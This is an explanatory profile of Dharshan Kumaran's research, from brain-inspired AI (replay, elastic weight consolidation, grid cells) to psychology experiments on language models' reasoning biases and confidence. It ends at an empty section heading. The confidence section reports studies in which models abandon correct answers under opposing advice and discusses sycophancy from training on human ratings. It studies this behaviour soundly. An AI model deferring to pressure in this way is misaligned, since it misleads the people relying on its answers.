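# Dharshan Kumaran on using cognitive science to understand AI systems

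## Brain research as a guide to building AI, to 2018

Dharshan Kumaran (born 1975) is an English neuroscientist at Google DeepMind, where he has worked on both designing and studying artificial intelligence (AI). He won world chess titles at under-12 and under-16 level, became a grandmaster in 1997, and has since retired from tournament play. He studies memory, especially the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people and animals need to remember particular events. His 2016 papers list him at both the Institute of Cognitive Neuroscience at University College London and DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, according to The Times Magazine.

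Until about 2018, Kumaran and his colleagues used findings about the brain to build AI systems. From 2022 they ran psychology experiments on language models, testing, for instance, whether believable content sways a model's logical reasoning as it sways people's, and how far a model's confidence in an answer can be trusted. Kumaran's remarks in the press are short and mostly explain single results, so his position has to be drawn from his papers, nearly all of which have several authors.

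### Two systems for learning

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. It learns by adjusting the weights to reduce the error in its outputs. All its knowledge is stored in the same weights, so a large adjustment to fit a new item also disturbs what they encoded before. Psychologists described this effect in 1989 and named it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old and new examples during training prevents it, because the weights then have to fit both. Animals do not have that option, since their experiences come one after another.

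In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published complementary learning systems theory, which explains how mammals might avoid the problem. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland restated and revised the theory in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). In their account, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, works much like the network just described and has to learn slowly for two reasons. Each experience is only one sample of the world, so small adjustments over many samples give a more accurate estimate of what is typical. The right change to any connection also depends on all the others, which are still disordered early in learning.

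An animal with only a slow learning system would not survive long, since it must learn to avoid a watering hole after meeting a lion there once. In the theory, the hippocampus makes this possible by storing the episode at once. It assigns each experience its own pattern of active neurons, even when two experiences are much alike (pattern separation), and strengthens the connections among those neurons. Later, part of the pattern, such as the sight of the watering hole, reactivates the rest, including the lion (pattern completion). The separate patterns keep memories from overwriting one another, but they also discard what the experiences have in common, so the hippocampus generalises poorly. Its capacity is also limited.

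Replay connects the two systems. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes and passes them, mixed with other memories, to the neocortex, which makes a small adjustment each time. This in effect turns a sequence of events into the shuffled training set that a network needs. Recordings from rodents support this account. Cells that fired one after another as an animal moved through a series of places fire again in sequence while it rests, about twenty times faster. Experiments that intervene on replay provide stronger evidence. Rats consolidate memories markedly worse when experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity that carry it.

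By 2016 some findings were hard to reconcile with the original theory, which had attributed generalisation to the neocortex. People who learn that A goes with B and B with C can quickly infer a link between A and C, and the hippocampus is involved in this inference. Kumaran and McClelland had proposed in 2012 that the hippocampus keeps the two memories separate and activates them together when the inference is needed, by feeding its output back in as a new input. A rival view is that the hippocampus merges the memories during learning. According to the 2016 paper, the evidence did not settle which view was correct.

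The speed of neocortical learning was the harder problem for the theory. Rats in one experiment took several weeks to learn six pairings of a flavour with a place in an arena where food lay hidden. They then learned two new pairings from a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after surgeons removed the hippocampus two days later. The neocortex had evidently learned fast. McClelland reproduced the effect in the same kind of network that had illustrated the theory in 1995. A network already trained on birds and fish quickly learned about a new bird that flies, without harm to its other knowledge. Learning about a bird that swims and cannot fly took far longer and required interleaved training. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that how fast the neocortex learns depends on prior knowledge. This amendment makes the theory harder to test, since a fast-forming cortical memory no longer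 counts against it unless the new information contradicts the old. But it is better than an ad hoc fix because it followed from the theory's own model.

They also gave replay a wider role. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one savage dog should not forget the savage one just because most dogs are friendly. If the hippocampus replays surprising or rewarding events more often than they occurred, the neocortex can learn from events that matter to the animal as well as from common ones.

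### Replay and protected weights in machines

By then, DeepMind had built an agent that used replay. Its Deep Q-Network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen through reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward. DeepMind published the work in 2015, with Kumaran as a co-author. Successive moments of a game are very similar, and a network that trains on them in order becomes unstable, so DQN stored its experiences in a memory buffer and trained on random samples from it. R&D World quoted Kumaran in 2016 as saying that such networks "exploit a memory buffer akin to the hippocampus".

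A buffer works less well for an agent learning many tasks over a long period, because the stored experience grows with the number of tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, drew on a different finding from biology. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged for months, and when experimenters shrink them, the mouse loses the skill. The brain seems to protect the connections that matter for an old task by making them harder to change. Kumaran was the thirteenth of the paper's fourteen authors.

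Their method, elastic weight consolidation, does something similar to a network that has learned task A and now starts on task B. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures error on the current task. The method adds a penalty:

L(θ) = Lᴮ(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here θ is the full set of weights, Lᴮ is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the present value of weight i, and θᵢᴬ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ estimates how sharply error on task A would rise if weight i moved, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, more stiffly the more task A depends on it. This can work because a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, so a good solution for B probably lies near the one for A.

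The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The network's learning from task A amounts to a probability distribution over the weights, which serves as the starting assumption for task B. This distribution can't be computed exactly, so the team replaced it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the old value. F, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, determines how narrow each curve is.

On handwritten digits, where each new task scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way, a network with ordinary training forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned new tasks and retained the old ones. In a harder test, an agent was trained on ten Atari games in random order, and each game counted for at most one point, which meant human-level play.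 With ordinary training, the agent's total score never exceeded one point. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned several games but scored lower than ten separate networks trained on one game each. These agents also kept a replay buffer for each game, so the experiment combined elastic weight consolidation with replay, both ideas borrowed from the brain.

One of the team's own checks showed that the method overstates how certain it is that some weights do not matter. They added noise only to weights that F marked as irrelevant, which should have done no harm, but performance fell as much as it did under noise that the penalty would resist only weakly. A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on digit tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting, though it slightly impairs new learning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took their success as "prima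 facie evidence" that the same principles may be fundamental to memory in the brain. That is a weak inference, because success in a machine shows that protecting important weights is enough to reduce forgetting but does not show whether the brain does it this way.

### The case for looking at the brain

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review, set out the general argument behind such work. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, was first author and Kumaran second of four. They argue that the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast, that very few of them will work, and that the human brain is the only proof that any does. The brain can therefore suggest new algorithms and help validate existing ones. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers already use, that is a reason to persist with it, even if its results so far are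 disappointing.

The review's best example is reinforcement learning, because ideas passed both ways between brain research and AI. Studies of animal conditioning helped to inspire a method in which a system learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal something very similar to that difference. The review's other cases, including replay and elastic weight consolidation, are also successes, so a reader cannot tell how often ideas from the brain fail to help engineers. The review does acknowledge that neuroscience has rarely supplied a finished solution and has mostly suggested where to start.

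The neuroscientist David Marr had distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system. The computational level is what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it does so, in what steps and with what representations. The implementation level is the physical material that carries out the steps. Two pocket calculators that both add match at the computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic level if one works in binary and the other in decimal. Hassabis and colleagues wanted facts about the brain at the computational and algorithmic levels, and were content to leave aside the details of neurons.

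Near its end, the review proposed using neuroscience to understand AI systems, which had become black boxes, because neuroscientists have long experience studying the brain as one. It called this approach "virtual brain analytics", which meant recording from single units of a network, mapping what each responds to, and silencing parts to see what fails, as researchers do with lesions in animals. AI researchers have an advantage because they can inspect and change every component of a network. This was one of many proposals in the 2017 paper, but it is the closest to Kumaran's later work.

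### Grid cells in an artificial navigator

A navigation study the next year used the brain in all these ways at once. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires whenever the animal is at one of a set of points that form a regular hexagonal lattice across the floor. Kumaran compared what they provide to a GPS signal in a remark to Wired that Synced (2018) reprinted. Neuroscientists thought that grid cells serve path integration, which means keeping track of one's position from one's own movements. They also suspected that the cells let an animal work out the direct line to a goal, but evidence for this was lacking.

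In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to path-integrate in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Kumaran was last author and one of three corresponding authors. The network was given its starting position, then only speed and turning signals, and had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells (cells that fire at one location) and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds of movement its error averaged 16 centimetres, compared with 91 for an untrained network. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units (25.2 per cent) developed hexagonal firing patterns like those of grid cells. The patterns clustered around three sizes, each about one and a half times the last, as in rodents. A hundred retrainings gave similar proportions. No grid-like units appeared when the researchers left out dropout, which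 silences a random half of the layer's units at each step.

The team then built the network into an agent that had to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent stored the activity of the grid layer when it first reached a goal and compared it with the current activity on later trips. When the team replaced the stored activity with activity from elsewhere in the arena, the agent went straight to that spot and circled there. Silencing the most grid-like units harmed navigation more than silencing others. In mazes of several rooms, the agent reached the goal more often than a human expert or an agent built on place cells, and it took shortcuts as soon as doors opened. In the post *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) tied the work to their "overarching philosophy" that "algorithms used for AI can meaningfully approximate elements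 of the brain". They added that earlier research on grid cells in the brain had made the agent easier to interpret by giving them clues about what to look for.

The main objection also arose from knowing what to look for. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, a 2022 conference paper, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how often path integration produces grid cells when researchers are not aiming for them. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the training method and, above all, how the network had to report its position. Most learned to path-integrate to within 10 centimetres. Few showed grid-like units, even though a single unit above the threshold counted as a success and the search favoured settings known to work.

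Whether grids appeared depended on the format in which the networks reported position. Neither plain coordinates nor simple bumps of activity produced them. Grids appeared reliably only when each simulated place cell had a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, tuned within narrow limits, and real place cells have no such ring. When the researchers gave the place cells the mixed sizes and multiple fields found in animals, the networks still path-integrated but the grids vanished. The size of the grid depended on the width of the bump, which the programmer had chosen. Ila Fiete, quoted in the McGovern Institute's *study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), said that networks without the special readout "usually" do not produce grid cells, "even though they still solve the path integration task".

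Much of this applies to models later than DeepMind's. DeepMind's model used simple bumps together with dropout. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that its grids disappear without dropout, as Banino and colleagues had already said. Schaeffer's group also cited an earlier criticism that the model's hexagonal patterns look no different from smoothed noise. If that is right, the 25.2 per cent figure is much less impressive. These criticisms affect the navigation results less, because the agent found its way with those units whatever their origin, and the false-goal test does not depend on how hexagonal they are.

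The group that had made the smoothed-noise criticism took the other side. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue that networks trained to path-integrate do develop hexagonal grids when their units, like neurons, cannot fire at negative rates, and they give a mathematical explanation. They also replied directly to Schaeffer's group, which led to further rebuttals. In one of these, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues repeated that such networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by other means.

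Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They considered the need for place cells of a kind nobody has observed a much more serious problem than the need for finely tuned settings, because the brain might use those settings. They concluded that path integration is only part of the explanation, since a model also needs a code from which position can be read precisely, and biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates. The 2018 claim about the purpose of grid cells therefore partly holds, but the claim that they emerge in "a generic network" looks wrong.

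### Language models and the question of how

The systems that Kumaran studied from 2022 were not built with a brain area in mind. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

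pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Only the gap matters, so logits of 12 and 10 would give the same result. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

McClelland still sees a link with the older theory. In the abstract of his 2026 talk at the AI conference ICLR, *Complementary Learning Systems in Brains and Machines*, he suggests that today's AI systems "in a sense" have complementary learning systems too. For psychologists, though, the more immediate attraction of language models is that they can ask a model and a person the same questions and compare the answers. They look for a behavioural signature, a pattern of choices or errors that a theory predicts and that can appear in people, animals or machines.

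A shared signature is mainly evidence of what a system computes, and may reveal little about how. In the grid-cell dispute, thousands of networks tracked their position equally well, most of them without grids. To infer a language model's algorithm from its answers, an experimenter needs a task on which rival algorithms would produce different answers. Otherwise, the experimenter has to look inside the model and interfere with it.

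## Human-like errors in logical reasoning, 2022 to 2024

People often judge an argument's logic by whether its content is believable or familiar. Psychologists call this a content effect and have found it in many kinds of reasoning. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for it in language models in a 2022 preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*. Kumaran was fifth of the seven authors. The preprint had no human participants, so the team reworded the problems to suit both people and models and ran the tests again. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues published the new results in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2024 as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. Kumaran was sixth of eight authors. A contributions note in a longer draft, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, credits him with advising throughout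 and contributing to the writing.

The second round covered five models, all long out of date. DeepMind's Chinchilla and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 were trained only to predict or fill in text. Flan-PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 were also trained to follow instructions. For comparison, 625 people in the United Kingdom answered one question from each of three tasks online. Another 360 took only the hardest task and were offered a 50 pence bonus for a correct answer.

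The researchers listed the permitted answers and calculated the probability each model assigned to each one as a continuation of the question, rather than having the models write out answers. In the two harder tasks, they took as the model's answer the one whose probability rose most when the question was added to the prompt. This stops a phrase from scoring highly merely because it is common.

### Puddles, whales and homework

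The easiest task was to complete a comparison. In one question, the researchers told people and models that puddles are bigger than seas, then asked whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. The logical answer contradicted common knowledge in some questions, as it does here, agreed with it in others, and involved nonsense words in the rest. There were 78 questions of each kind. People and models were nearly always right, and the researchers detected no effect of content on accuracy in either, probably because the task was too easy. Chinchilla showed a much stronger content effect when the researchers removed the instructions before each question.

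Syllogisms were harder. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of a valid syllogism with an unbelievable conclusion:

All mammals walk.
Whales are mammals.
Therefore whales walk.

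The argument that all mammals walk, whales are mammals, and so whales walk is valid, because whales would have to walk if both premises were true. The conclusion is false only because the first premise is false, which doesn't affect validity. The argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers is invalid, even though every statement in it is true. The same form of argument would prove that mice are insects, since both need oxygen.

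In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable. Lampinen and colleagues wrote new syllogisms in sets of four, so that the same three things appeared in valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. People and all five models did better when logic and belief agreed. The regressions in the longer draft imply that Chinchilla was right on 75 per cent of those problems and 44 per cent of those where logic and belief conflicted. The figures were 85 and 27 per cent for the medium PaLM 2, and 92 and 50 per cent for Flan-PaLM 2. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the medium PaLM 2 was mostly answering by believability. Logic affected the answers of people and the three stronger models more when the conclusion was unbelievable, but this was not true of Chinchilla or the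 medium PaLM 2.

The third task was the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. There are four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards need to be turned over to check the rule that any card with a D has a 3 on its back. In a realistic version from the 2024 study, each card describes a child, with what the child is doing on one side and whether their homework is done on the other. The rule is that children who are playing games must have finished their homework.

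| Card | Abstract | Realistic | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" part true | D | playing video games | Yes, the back may break the rule |
| "If" part false | F | eating dinner | No, the rule does not cover it |
| "Then" part true | 3 | homework done | No, nothing on the back can break the rule |
| "Then" part false | 7 | homework not done | Yes, the back may break the rule |

Most people correctly choose D but pick 3 instead of 7. In the realistic version, it is much easier to see the need to check the child with unfinished homework.

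Everyone in the study had to choose exactly two cards, which gives a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. People did badly overall, though better on realistic rules. The researchers separately analysed the slowest 15 per cent, who had spent more than 80 seconds on the problem. For a typical rule, this group's accuracy, as estimated by regression, was about 38 per cent with realistic content and 16 per cent with arbitrary content, compared with about 12 and 8 per cent for the faster majority. Realistic problems took longer to read, but their advantage remained after the researchers controlled for response time.

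The models generally did better than people, and they too found realistic rules easier. This effect was statistically significant in three of the five models and marginal in the other two. When people made mistakes, they tended to choose the two cards named in the rule, an error called matching bias. The models did this less often and more often chose a card to which the rule did not apply, such as the F. The team also tested rules made by shuffling the realistic ones, such as a rule that doctors must have a parachute. People did poorly on these, but the models scored well above chance, and the PaLM 2 models did better than on the sensible rules. Familiar terms may therefore have helped the models even when the rule made no sense, which differs from psychologists' usual explanation of why people do better on realistic rules.

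The team also compared the models' confidence with people's response times. It measured confidence as the gap in log-probability between a model's top two answers, after the correction for common phrases. Models were more confident when they were right, and less confident when a conclusion contradicted common beliefs. On the first two tasks, but not on the Wason task, models were also more confident on the questions people answered faster, even after the team controlled for content and correctness.

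### What could cause the pattern

Lampinen and colleagues concluded that content effects can arise in a network that learns from large amounts of human-written text, without any built-in mechanism specific to humans. Many psychologists attribute human reasoning to two systems, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and logical, but Lampinen and colleagues argued in the 2024 paper that one network can show both kinds of behaviour. Models gave biased answers when they responded directly, and a strong model did much better on arbitrary and nonsense Wason rules when prompted to write out steps first. They added that people may still have control mechanisms that the models lack.

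The paper leaves two explanations open. Models may copy errors that people made in the training text, or they may develop the bias for the same reason people do, because believable statements are usually true and relying on them usually works. The authors suggested changing the training data to find out which explanation is right, and noted that their models had been trained on far more text than any person could read.

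The published article makes more cautious claims than the earlier, longer draft. The draft has a passage on whether people and models share underlying reasoning processes and brain-like mechanisms. The article's main text omits this passage, and its abstract adds that people and models sometimes behave differently.

### From shared errors to shared reasoning

The argument for giving psychology experiments to models is that psychologists have long had to study minds from behaviour alone. Comparing problems with the same logic but different content, for example, can reveal a content effect that a plain accuracy score would not. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) was an early attempt at this with a model from OpenAI. On problems posed as short stories, GPT-3 did about as well as people or better. But it failed badly at causal reasoning and showed no sign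 of directed exploration, which means trying an option to learn about it. Small changes to the stories could also make its answers much worse, so a good result on one wording may not mean much.

None of this shows that a model reasons as people do, since systems that behave alike can work differently, as in the grid-cell dispute. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of decision-making, accepts this but holds that different behaviour implies different mechanisms. That is too strong, because the test itself can produce differences. In the Wason task, people clicked on cards one at a time and could change their minds, while the models had to give both cards in a single phrase. In some cases, the models' errors also moved closer to people's when the researchers scored the answers differently. The different errors are therefore only moderate evidence of different reasoning.

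Models may also have been trained on text about the experiments. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), citing Mitchell and Krakauer among others, lists contaminated training data and the lack of lived experience as reasons for caution. Lampinen and colleagues addressed contamination by writing new problems. This rules out memorized answers to those problems, but a model's training data may still include explanations of how the Wason task works, which are common in articles and course materials. The model may also have picked up human errors from ordinary text, as Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2024) concluded that models often mimic human biases in their training data but can overcome some of them.

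Results can also depend on how a question is worded. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that if a model stands in for people, its answers should still match theirs after a question is reworded, and that researchers need to check this for every new use. The paper criticises using models in place of human participants, which the content-effects study did not propose, but that study faced the same difficulty. The researchers gave people and models nearly the same instructions, then tried removing the instructions, adding worked examples and changing the scoring. The direction of the effect mostly stayed the same, but accuracy changed. Under one scoring method, the large PaLM 2 scored above 75 per cent on every kind of Wason rule, while several models called every syllogism valid. It is safer to rely on the direction of these results than on any of the scores.

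Razeghi and colleagues found that models calculate more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, and questioned whether models that depend on content in this way were "actually reasoning". Lampinen and colleagues replied that people also rely on content, so abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that models can't be reasoning because they are sensitive to content, since people would fail the same test. But it gives no reason to think that the sensitivity has the same cause in models and people.

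### Content effects in newer models

By late 2025 the best models had almost no content effect on simple syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared accuracy when logic and belief agreed with accuracy when they conflicted. The four best models were less than two percentage points less accurate when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell from 100 to 99.2 per cent. Twelve of the 14 models lost some accuracy, and the average drop was 10.8 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, fell from 82.0 to 35.2 per cent.

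The large gaps in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting problems are less informative than they look. Poddar's team counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing problems were invalid, while 58 of the 78 conflicting ones were valid. A model that always answered "invalid" would therefore show a gap of about 52 points. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a model trained to reason step by step, scored 86.3 per cent on agreeing problems and 58.3 per cent on conflicting ones, but it accepted only 42.8 per cent of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. Those acceptance rates alone would produce a gap of about 30 points, so the result is no evidence that content affected its answers. The near-perfect scores do not have this problem, because a model that favoured "invalid" would get many valid arguments wrong.

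The content of the rule still clearly affected how well reasoning models did on the Wason task. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared rules about what someone must do with arbitrary rules about cards. All nine models did better on the "must" rules, by 5 to 45 points depending on the model and prompt. Without examples, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, got 98.8 per cent of the "must" rules right and 60 per cent of the arbitrary ones. The "must" rules also made more everyday sense, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of obligation from that of familiarity.

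Abe's team also tested for matching bias by putting "not" into the rules. This changes which cards would confirm a rule, so someone looking for confirmation should change their choice, while someone matching words will keep choosing the card the rule mentions. The models' errors fitted matching better, at least on "must" rules. This is closer to the human pattern than what the 2024 study found, though the strongest models made few such errors on those rules.

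Training a model to reason at length does not seem to remove bias in general. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked this training, using 30 problems about other biases, such as anchoring (being swayed by a number one has just seen). The reasoning models were no less biased in any of the four model families. On biases other than anchoring, the models mostly erred in the opposite direction to people.

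Researchers have found it harder to establish what happens inside the models. In October 2025, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) still called the mechanisms behind the bias poorly understood. Kim, Valentino and Freitas had begun to study them that year by tracing how models handle syllogisms. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), they found a three-stage circuit for the logic, and other parts of the network that encode beliefs can contaminate it. Some engineers prefer not to let the model make the final judgement. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each argument into formal logic and uses a theorem prover to decide whether it is valid.

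The best evidence so far on whether people and models share a mechanism comes from a different kind of problem, such as inferring that Leo is taller than Owen because Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, distinguished two ways of reaching such answers. One is to compare positions in an ordering already learned, as when judging that windmills are larger than toasters, which should be easier when the items are far apart in the ordering. The other is to work through the given statements one by one, which should be harder when the items are far apart because it takes more steps. In an experiment with 40 people, accuracy rose with distance for a learned ordering and fell for a new one. Fifteen of 18 language models showed the same reversal.

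On this account, a content effect arises when a learned ordering conflicts with the statements in the question. Without step-by-step reasoning, models did better with true statements than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Accuracy on the reversed statements improved with more reasoning in 98 of the 110. People ordering animals by weight also did worse when the statements were shuffled.

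Russin's team then took one language model, Qwen3-32B, and erased the pattern of activity that encoded an item's place in a familiar ordering. The model got worse at questions that relied on prior knowledge, but could still infer answers from statements in the question. Silencing 32 components that process those statements had the opposite effect. These results show that the model has two largely separate mechanisms. The evidence for people is much weaker. It consists of behaviour that fits the theory, earlier findings from patients with damage to the front of the brain, and a drug study with 11 people in each group. The team acknowledges that the theory also doesn't account for the belief bias that persists in people even when they take their time and reason aloud.

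Lampinen and colleagues left open whether language models show content effects because they copy human mistakes. In the same experiments, Russin's team also trained small networks from scratch on artificial orderings, one of which appeared far more often than the rest. These networks developed content effects even though they had no human text to copy. Copying human mistakes is therefore not necessary for the effect, although language models may still have copied some.

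## Confidence, changes of mind and declining to answer, 2025 to 2026

From 2025 Kumaran led several papers on models' confidence, which had been only a side measure in the content-effects study. Confidence matters in practice because a model that gives medical information, for example, does less harm if it is unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and then declines to answer or asks for help. Kumaran is first and corresponding author of two papers on how models use their confidence. One tests when they change an answer, and the other when they decline to give one.

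### Measuring confidence

Researchers calculate log-probability confidence from the model's logits, using the probability assigned to its chosen answer. Verbal confidence is the model's reply, in words or numbers, to a question about how likely its answer is to be correct.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

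A system can have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who is 100 per cent confident in every right answer and 99 per cent confident in every wrong one. That person has perfect discrimination but terrible calibration. A model that gets 70 per cent of questions right and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the wrong answers.

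Poor calibration is the easier fault to correct. Kumaran's papers use temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

confidenceᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The researchers choose τ on a separate set of questions, to bring confidence as close as possible to accuracy. For one model they found a τ of 3.3, which would lower the leading answer's probability from 0.88 to 0.65 if the logits were 2 and 0. When there are only two possible answers, τ doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so it cannot improve discrimination.

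Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones.

### Changing an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why a chatbot may stubbornly defend a wrong answer, yet abandon a right one as soon as someone objects. Their preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*. Most of the preprint's results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

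Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city, and the researchers recorded its confidence, measured from log-probabilities. They then gave it the question again, with advice, and asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". People would remember their first answer either way, but a language model has only the text in its prompt, so the researchers could hide the answer completely and measure the effect of seeing it.

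The advice supposedly came from another language model, which did not exist. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the prompt included an accuracy rating for the adviser, from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of conditions.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden from it and 13.1 per cent when the answer was visible. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. With opposing advice, it changed 85.0 per cent of hidden answers and 39.2 per cent of visible ones. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information. Psychologists call this a choice-supportive bias.

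The team tested whether Gemma was just copying the answer it was shown, and found that it was not. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers sometimes presented a wrong answer as Gemma's own. Gemma changed 74.5 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with 8.8 per cent of its real answers, which were all correct. The bias persisted with made-up cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so Gemma was not merely relying on the prompt over its stored knowledge. But the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model.

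*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports this with other experiments. It reports that six open models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. They were less overconfident when their answers were presented as the user's. Kumaran's team had attributed the bias to a "drive for self-consistency". A simpler possible explanation is that training teaches chat models to treat text in their own turn as reliable.

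To judge the response to advice, the team compared Gemma with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model's first confidence in answer B is p, and an adviser with accuracy a recommends A. Confidence in B should then become

(1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)]

If p is 0.8 and a is 0.7, opposing advice should lower confidence to 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence changed after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times as much as the rule allows. A change that large would lower 0.8 to about 0.37 and reverse the choice. After agreeing advice, the ratio was only 1.10.

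The formula also implies that the model should switch only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. For advisers with accuracies of 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the switching points should therefore be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, but Gemma's were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is guessing, yet Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its confidence was above 0.77. However, the ideal observer takes the prompt literally, and a prompt that offers a contrary opinion and a chance to change may itself hint that the first answer was wrong.

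The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal observer's.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposes | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When Gemma saw its answer and was then contradicted, its confidence was nearly right, but only because the two biases largely cancelled out.

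The choice-supportive bias resembles people's. In one experiment, people judged the general direction of a field of moving dots and then estimated it exactly, and their estimates shifted towards their first judgement. The overreaction to opposing advice is unlike people's behaviour, since people tend to favour information that agrees with their choices. The comparison is uneven, though, because the clearest evidence comes from trials in which Gemma could not see its choice, and people always know theirs. When Gemma could see its answer, its confidence was usually above 0.9 already, which left little room for agreeing advice to raise it. In those trials, opposing advice still had about twice the proper effect after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

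The team considered whether training on human ratings caused the biases, since it can make models sycophantic, meaning too ready to defer to others. They argued that a merely deferential model would also overreact to agreement and would not stick to its own visible answers, but they did not test models without that training. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the team could not compare it with Bayes' rule because its logits were not available.

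### Declining to answer

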